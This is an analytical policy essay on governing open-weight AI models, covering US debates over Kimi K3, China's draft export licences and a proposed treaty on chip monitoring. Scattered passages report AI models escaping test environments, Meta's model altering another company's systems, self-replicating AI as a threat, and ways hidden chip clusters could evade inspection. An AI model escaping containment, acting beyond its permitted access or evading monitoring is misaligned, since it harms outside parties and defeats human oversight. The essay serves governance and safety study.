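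#### Whether closed models are any safer

The programmer who blogs as antirez replied to Amodei that the first serious AI accident will very likely happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly. The Hugging Face break-in fits this prediction. The July letter also points out that closed models can be misused or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

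This is a good reason to supervise laboratories more closely, but it doesn't show that releasing weights is safe. A laboratory can shut down a model that misbehaves, although OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to do so in September. According to cybersecurity researchers cited by MacCarthy, K3 escaped from a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Every organisation that downloads K3 now has to contain it with its own methods, and some will be less careful than the researchers.

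Critics also accuse Amodei of talking down open models to protect Anthropic from cheaper competition. Anthropic would benefit from a ban, but Amodei opposes one. Mandatory tests could still burden its competitors, though he supports exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The letter's signatories have interests too, as Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing to the companies that run open models. OpenAI signed the letter but is reportedly still lobbying against open weights, The Decoder writes. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't settle which arguments are right.

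Open weights may do less to spread power than the signatories suggest. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei has argued that they only partly prevent a few companies from dominating, because people still need computing power to train and run the models. K3 supports his argument, since most people who want to use it will have to rent it from a company with enough chips.

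#### Waiting for demonstrated harm

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for a product that its maker can withdraw. It works badly for the most dangerous models if their weights are published, because by the time harm was demonstrated, it would be too late to prevent further copies.

A government that acts on speculation could block many useful models that would never have hurt anyone. Testing before release partly solves this problem, because testers can measure a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

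### Requiring a licence to publish

A government could require developers to get a licence before they publish weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on exporting closed models instead exempted weights that anyone could download. A company needed permission to send an advanced model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world.

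Export controls depend on knowing who receives an item, so without the exemption developers would have had to check every user's identity and could not have offered open downloads. An article on Just security, a law and policy site, argues that export controls would therefore destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

A licence would also not have stopped K3, since Moonshot published it from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". The moment before publication is a very good chokepoint, but Washington controls it only for American developers. Another Just Security article warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push the world's universities, startups and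 governments towards Chinese models. If so, a strict American licence could leave about as many powerful models in circulation, with more of them from companies that American regulators can't reach.

American licensing would also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment protects publishing and courts have long treated software source code as a form of expression. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas people don't read weights, which mainly instruct a machine.

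Another article on the legal site Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be speech themselves. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason and is restricting as little speech as possible. Preventing a pandemic would surely be a compelling reason, but requiring a licence for every large model might restrict more speech than necessary.

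Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is an open question whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This seems prudent. When American states licensed films, the Supreme Court made censors decide quickly and justify a ban in court. Similar rules for weights would be a small burden on the government if weights turn out not to be speech, and might keep courts from striking down the licensing system if they are.

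### Restricting the companies that host models

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A ban on possessing the files would be nearly impossible to enforce, because officials would have to search private computers for them. A ban on offering a model commercially is more realistic, especially for one as large as K3, because most users depend on a host with a known address.

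K3's licence unintentionally makes this easier. According to Graham and Xu, any company with annual revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3. They think nearly all cloud platforms exceed that threshold. If the US government prohibited dealings with Moonshot, American hosts could not sign the agreement and therefore could not legally sell access to K3. Companies that run K3 only for their own use need no agreement. GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence with no such condition, so a ban on dealing with its developer would affect hosts much less.

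The administration considered several measures of this kind in July. It could have added Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were "on the table". Officials were reportedly also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The year before, according to The Week's *AI*, they had discussed a version that would have let a company host such a model only if it guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Few hosts could honestly guarantee that, so the order might have worked much like a ban.

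Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A group of 200 smaller technology companies argued to the administration that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

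MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. In response to the usual objection that criminals would ignore a ban, he argues that they also ignore gun laws, which have still made people safer in many countries. Most people who wanted a banned model would look for it on Hugging Face or a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. A ban would drive the model underground, where ordinary companies and users would be less likely to want it.

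MacCarthy is probably right about casual misuse. A teenager who wants help with a computer virus may give up if the first few websites have removed the model. A foreign intelligence service would keep looking, and after one download it would need no further help from an American company. A ban on hosting could therefore greatly reduce harms that require many users, such as fraud, but would offer much less protection against harms that a single well-equipped group could cause.

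### Testing before release

Testing a model before release gives its developer the chance to decide against releasing it. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy. This exemption is odd, because a developer can later fix a problem the review missed in a hosted model, but not in weights that people have already downloaded.

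During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after the model went on sale. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If it discovered a similar fault in that version four weeks after publication, it could warn people who had downloaded the weights but could not correct their copies.

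A common objection is that testing an open model is pointless, because users can remove the safeguards that helped it pass. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, for example by distillation. That is true, but it doesn't show that the test would be meaningful. A better answer is to test the version an attacker would use. Evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves, retrain the model on dangerous material and measure how much it would help an attacker. An open model would pass only if it stayed reasonably safe after these changes.

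This standard would be stricter than the one for hosted models, whose operators can use classifiers, check customers and switch the model off. But it would not have to prevent all publication. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that how open a model is should depend on a risk assessment, so a developer could give vetted researchers access to a model that was too dangerous to release to everyone. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer.

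Amodei says testing would need to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part, and he thinks it might do so to prevent biological attacks. MacCarthy would make passing the test a condition of access to the American market, which would give Chinese companies a commercial reason to comply. Beijing has its own reasons to control the publication of AI models and has proposed export controls on them, as Thorbecke reports in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*.

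### What Washington had decided by December 2026

By early December, Americans could still legally download, modify and run K3. No general rule required a licence to publish weights, and there was no public sign that the administration had adopted the Entity List, sanctions or hosting measures it considered in July.

The restrictions in force apply to what the government itself uses. In December 2025 the annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The Department of Homeland Security has since excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see the DeepSeek restrictions as a further sign that the government is turning to its supply-chain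 powers to deal with security risks.

Purchasing rules avoid most of the legal problems. A government can choose its own software, and order its own agencies to delete a model, without telling anyone else what to publish. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September worked through government purchasing, partly because an outright ban on downloads might be unlawful. The federal ban on DeepSeek could also influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026).

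On 20 November the two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, called for much wider rules that would ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their report compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove that equipment and later had to add another $3 billion. After six years, the removal is still unfinished.

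The comparison with Huawei helps explain dependence but not recall. If a power company builds its control room around a Chinese model, replacing it will become more expensive every year, so an early rule could save money and make a later shutdown easier. But a company that deletes K3 can download it again the same afternoon, whereas a Huawei radio is gone from the network for good once workers take it down. The recommendations also would not restrict most private use. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models.

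Congress is also considering safety rules that would apply regardless of where a model was made. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The act would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful AI models and generally let states enforce laws at least as strict. It had not become law.

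The administration has acted more firmly on the chips that Chinese companies use to train their models. A rule issued on 16 November restricts their access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). It also formally repealed the unenforced January 2025 rule. Amodei had recommended tighter chip controls, partly because they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. The new rule could delay K3's successors, but it exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It is unclear how far that exemption helps Alibaba, an online retailer that also develops Qwen.

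## Licensing the export of weights: China's draft rules

The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can make a company in Beijing get a licence before it publishes a model's weights. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed licensing exports of the country's largest and highest-ranked models. They want to add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

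### Human control and other motives

The commerce ministry said the AI controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Human control is a stated aim of the draft, unlike California's toy ban or the American robot ban. But the ministry's main example was of people misusing AI rather than losing control of it: hostile groups could use malicious code written by AI against infrastructure or government systems. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) discusses a July speech in which President Xi Jinping also warned against loss of control, and notes that "control" there means more than preventing an AI from going rogue.

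Much of the list has little to do with either danger, such as software that translates China's minority languages, designs for memory chips and methods of making very thin solar wafers. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, the catalogue has recently listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees the new draft as a response to Western countries' own "sovereignty requirements" on technology, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

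The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). This policy is sensible for protecting a commercial lead but poor for containing a dangerous ability, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous after a better model comes out.

### Three tiers of openness

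Chinese scholars had been arguing for some time that the rules for open-weight models should depend on how sensitive the model is. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a court roundtable in May. Developers would only have to notify the government of ordinary open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears directly on national security.

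The October draft has a similar structure. Most AI remains free to export, powerful models need a licence, and the most sensitive technologies can't be exported. The banned group includes AI that is very good at writing malicious code and changing it to avoid detection. It also covers the ability to escape from isolated test environments and the ability to self-replicate, according to Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI. Other bans apply to models trained on China's most sensitive data and to advanced agents used in defence or core government systems. The bans apply only to exports, so Chinese organisations could still build and use such systems at home.

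Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted developers to keep a model's weights private if the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists no AI entry with such a test. The biomedicine section bans the export of certain techniques for modifying pathogens, but a model that could explain those techniques would need a licence only if it came under one of the AI entries.

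### The tests for a frontier model

A model's core technology needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export, on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The licence would cover the weights and also unpublished source code, architecture designs and methods for training the model or running it faster.

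No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have met the computing test. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. Four Chinese models meet the size test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

A model can be over one threshold and far below the other because of a design called *mixture of experts*. The developer divides much of the model into many smaller networks, and the model uses only a few of them for each *token*, a word or fragment of a word. A common rule of thumb for the computing involved is:

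Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × number of training tokens

The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. By this formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If every parameter were active, 7 trillion tokens would be enough. As ChinaTalk points out, the computing test therefore makes models that use only some of their parameters at a time look weaker than they are.

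The size test applies to them only if officials count every parameter, as ChinaTalk assumes they will. If officials counted only active parameters, this Qwen model would be below 5% of the threshold. Even with a clear counting rule, a developer could avoid the licence by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is harder for developers to design around, but also harder for regulators to apply. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree because they use different tests. A model might need a licence because it came tenth in one narrow skill, or because it was cheap and popular. Ranks are also relative, so there will always be ten leading models, even if none is dangerous, and a dangerous model will drop out of the top ten once enough others overtake it. Tests of what a model can do, like those in the banned cyber category, would be a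 better guide to which weights should stay private.

### Kimi K3 and a model for a home computer

With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 clearly meets the size test, but it apparently falls short of the computing test. It probably met the ranking test in July, when it led a leaderboard for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. One test is enough, so Moonshot would have needed a licence if the rules had applied then. It doesn't need one for the published weights now, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot would need a licence to export a successor of the same size, or any of K3's core training code that it has kept private.

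The weights of a model with 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, and fit on a high-end home graphics card. Such a model has 2% of the parameters needed to meet the size test. To meet the computing test, its developer would have to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens, using five times as much computing as China's largest known training runs. It could still meet the ranking test if it became one of the most used models in the world or excelled at a particular skill.

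| Test | Kimi K3 | 40-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| 10^26 FLOP | Apparently not | Almost certainly not |
| World top ten | Probably, at release | Possible but unlikely |

Most AI that can run on a home computer, phone or toy would need no licence under these tests. The ministry has also said that "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device doesn't count as exporting a large model, but it has not defined "lightweight". JT&N warns companies that calling something an on-device model may not be enough to exempt it, because giving a customer a compressed version is different from giving them the full weights.

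This leaves a large gap for recall, because millions of households could run the smaller model offline. Officials can reasonably reply that the larger model is likely to be more dangerous. But small models improve too, and a future small model with K3's present abilities could fall well below both fixed thresholds and outside the top ten.

A small model built for a robot may need a licence under a different rule. On 30 November China announced export controls on certain legged robots, starting on 29 December. The controls also cover some software and technology specially designed for legged robots of any kind, including technology for deciding what tasks to perform, according to ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026). The commerce ministry said it imposed them because such robots have military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

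### Selling access or handing over weights

The draft treats using a model differently from possessing it. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Answering a foreign customer's question from a server in China is therefore not an export. The American order in June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5.

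The same restricted model could reach foreigners in five ways:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | Not an export | Yes |
| Developer's own servers abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence | Yes, while it controls the servers |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence | Only if the customer cooperates |
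| Weights published for everyone | Export with an automatic licence | No |
| Light version on a user's device | Not an export of the large model | Only if the device accepts remote commands |

Selling access keeps the developer in control, and the draft gives Chinese companies a reason to choose this route, since it involves no licence.

The treatment of published weights is much harder to defend on safety grounds. A company would need an ordinary licence to deliver a restricted model to one hospital in Kenya, but would get an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide, where the hospital could also obtain it. The American rule of January 2025 had the same inconsistency.

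Beijing has strategic reasons for this leniency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. Publishing weights also wins China influence in developing countries. Chinese banks and government offices can run open models on their own machines, so no supplier can cut them off.

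Webster suggests another reason, which is that Chinese models trail American ones, so officials may expect American laboratories to encounter any extraordinary danger first. That would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This plan is reasonable if the Americans notice and disclose the danger before a Chinese model that shares it becomes public.

### Whether an automatic licence controls anything

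The ministry says that companies could go ahead with eligible exports as soon as they register them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. But China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods, which it has used since 2004, usually take ten working days, Colville writes.

In ten working days, officials could run some tests on a model and ask the developer to wait if they found something alarming. If the company can publish as soon as it files the form, officials will learn about the model at the same time as everyone else. Chen's proposal included a security assessment for frontier models, but the ministry has described no such check for automatic licences.

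Colville thinks Beijing mainly wants to monitor releases for now, but points out that the system would also let it delay or block them later. Webster notes that the government could already stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by other means. A licence would make this power easier to use routinely, because companies would have to report each restricted release in advance. The same power makes future releases less certain for foreign companies that build on Chinese models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) raises this concern for Indian businesses.

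Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, not for banned ones, so the draft's firmest limit on open weights is the ban on dangerous cyber abilities. The ban would not apply to technology that was already public.

### How companies have responded

The ministries began collecting information before the rules were final. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. They must say who will receive the technology and what it is for. Companies must also register when control of a listed technology passes to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this requirement to Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal.

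Registration has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that runs AI models more efficiently, four days after the announcement. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that registration can be quick, but it is weaker evidence of how officials would handle a licence application for a model that worried them.

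Developers have also become more cautious about releasing models that can hack. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before publication, every downloaded copy starts out safer, though a skilled user may be able to restore some of that ability by retraining the model.

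The draft may not have caused all of this. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba had also kept an earlier Qwen model closed, and Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba can earn money by hosting its models on its own cloud. But the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI by early July, so companies had some warning.

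The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had not published final rules by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the South Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, says the final scope is undecided. Until the rules take effect, companies have to register their exports but don't need the proposed licences. The exemption for public technology gives them a reason to publish weights before then, because those weights will be permanently outside the new controls.

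## A proposed treaty limit on AI chips outside monitored sites

China's draft rules apply to models that already exist, and a licence can't stop somebody from stealing a model. A more drastic approach is to prevent companies from training the most dangerous models, by controlling the chips they need. Chips suit this purpose because people can't copy them the way they can copy a model's weights.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would limit AI chips outside monitored sites. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published it in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think nobody knows how to keep such a system under control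 and that building one could lead to human extinction, so the treaty's main purpose is to keep humans in control. No government has adopted it, and the researchers concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

### Limits on training and on chips

The draft sorts training runs by the total computation they use:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
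- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody needs permission.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. China's largest known training runs used about 20 times the proposed maximum, and the threshold in Beijing's draft export rules is 100 times as high. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

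To prevent secret training, the draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep together outside monitored sites. The maximum is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, as much as 16 H100s have. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each could be kept in the same unmonitored building, but a third would exceed the limit.

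Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four draft agreements. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' proposal would start regulating clusters at about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre's at about 1,000. Both would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

### How officials would find, gather and watch the chips

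The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first two seats on its Executive Council. Each member country would have to find the chips on its own territory. Owners would report their clusters, and officials would check these reports against sales records from chipmakers and server companies. Officials would also interview technicians, study satellite images and electricity use, and pay people to hand chips over.

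Officials would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to the limit of 16, would take about two years. But the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, so on the plan's own timetable they would miss that deadline for the smallest ones.

The largest data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had inspectors and cameras. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared sites. Their owners would keep the chips and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because many companies already rent computing power this way.

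New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

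At the monitored sites, inspectors would need to tell training from inference, since the treaty allows people to keep using existing models. Inspectors could check the cables between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than inference does. An operator who installs slow cables can serve customers but can't easily train a large model. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun a sample of the work the operator had declared. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

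### How long sixteen chips would take

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft uses as its yardstick. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of this:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, the owner of a permitted cluster of sixteen H100s could secretly reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

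Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. Two years is still a long time to spend on one model, but it leaves less margin than five years would.

Better algorithms would reduce the margin further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years it would be 27 times lower, and sixteen H100s could match today's 10^24-FLOP model in about 68 days instead of five years. On the faster assumptions, they would need 27 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a single year of progress would cut the five years to one month.

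The chip limit therefore won't work for long if algorithms keep improving this quickly, which is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. The technical body could lower the chip limit instead, but it would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that individuals should own no more than about eight unmonitored H100 chips. They concede that "something would be lost", but argue that hampering a few people's projects with too low a limit is better than everyone dying because the limit was too high. They also say that few people would notice the limit, because nine H100s would cost at least $270,000.

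Halving the number of chips doubles the training times, to about 37 days and ten years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they cancel that increase in less than eight months. The lower limit has more effect on who can run large models, because eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory.

### Running models that already exist

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte (1,000 GB), which fits in the 1,280 GB that the treaty would allow. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore keep running a model that the treaty would forbid anyone to train.

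Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is slightly too big for the chips allowed outside monitored sites. Notebookcheck suggests running it on a server with 1,440 GB of chip memory, which would have to be in a monitored site. But K3's files use about 4.5 bits for each parameter, and compressing them to three bits would shrink them to about 1.05 terabytes, with some loss of quality. An owner who didn't mind slow answers could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which the limit doesn't count.

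Scher and colleagues left this gap on purpose. They say governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public, and that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence. They hope to prevent only large modifications, through the 10^23-FLOP limit on further training. That limit would not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards, which takes far less computation.

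Their judgement about existing models is already becoming dated. If open models lag by as much as usual, one with Mythos 5's hacking skills should be downloadable by about February 2027. A treaty that took effect after that would leave the model in circulation, and people could run it on permitted clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

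### What governments could not undo

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classifies each by how easily governments could reverse it.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners evade monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter or punish violations |
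| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train models across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; world politics makes a US–China agreement harder |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods get more ability from less training; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases an AI that can survive and spread without human help |

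Unlike new knowledge and copied files, most of the political failures are reversible. A state's refusal to allow inspections may be an exception, because its laboratories might develop a dangerous model before the state changes its mind.

Developing a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if nobody releases it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer within hours, but proving to a rival government that no copy survives is much harder. Developers train a large model on many chips at once, each holding some or all of the weights, and save many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

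Barnett rates the spread of chips as difficult to reverse in the table, but also writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The first rating seems more reasonable if governments control production, because AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock with no new supply would shrink.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first too dangerous to exist. Barnett concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence. This is a bold answer to Collingridge's dilemma, and on its own it could justify almost any restriction at any time. The argument is more persuasive for measures that impose little burden, such as recording where large stocks of chips are, than for closing an industry.

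### Renting out computing power instead of selling chips

One of the cheaper measures Barnett suggests is for governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent cloud computing power instead. They could still train and run models, but the chips would stay in a few large data centres that officials can find.

Suppose a university needs 32 H100s for two months. If it buys them, it has a cluster twice the treaty limit for years, and may later resell the chips to somebody it knows little about. If it rents them, the cloud company can give them to another customer after two months, or cut off the university at once if officials discover something dangerous. The difference between buying and renting chips is much like the difference between publishing a model's weights and hosting the model.

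The limit would be a fairly small change for many companies, since most AI computing power is already in large data centres and small firms often rent it. It would not require a treaty. A government could begin with domestic chip sellers, although buyers might then turn to sellers abroad.

Some buyers have good reasons to own their chips, such as keeping sensitive data in-house or avoiding dependence on a provider's prices and goodwill. The treaty would let them keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, enough for many uses. Barnett's advice gives no figure for a small buyer, so the policy could be mild or severe depending on where a government set the limit.

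Renting alone also doesn't prevent misuse. A cloud company that never checks what its customers are doing can cut off a dangerous project only after someone else notices it.

### Smuggled and hidden chips

Smuggling is the most obvious practical objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

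The danger depends on how many of these chips someone can gather unnoticed. The table gives training times at 40% use, the draft plan's deadlines, and the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe for the three middle sizes.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | A very large site with its own power lines |
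| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | Day 100 | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | Nothing unusual |

Satellite detection gets much worse below about 10,000 chips. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods, but owners trying to hide a site could probably make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

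A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train a prohibited model in a month, but it would look fairly ordinary from above. Officials would therefore have to rely on sales records, informers and staff who report their employers. The draft treaty offers these informers and staff asylum and protection from retaliation.

The treaty might succeed even if officials missed many small clusters, as long as they found the large ones. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level it considers dangerous, so one illegal run at 10^24 FLOP would probably not be a disaster. If a dangerous model took 10^27 FLOP, the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to train it, and one of 100,000 would need nearly ten months. This safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, the 80 years would fall to about three after three years.

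### Surveillance and lost research

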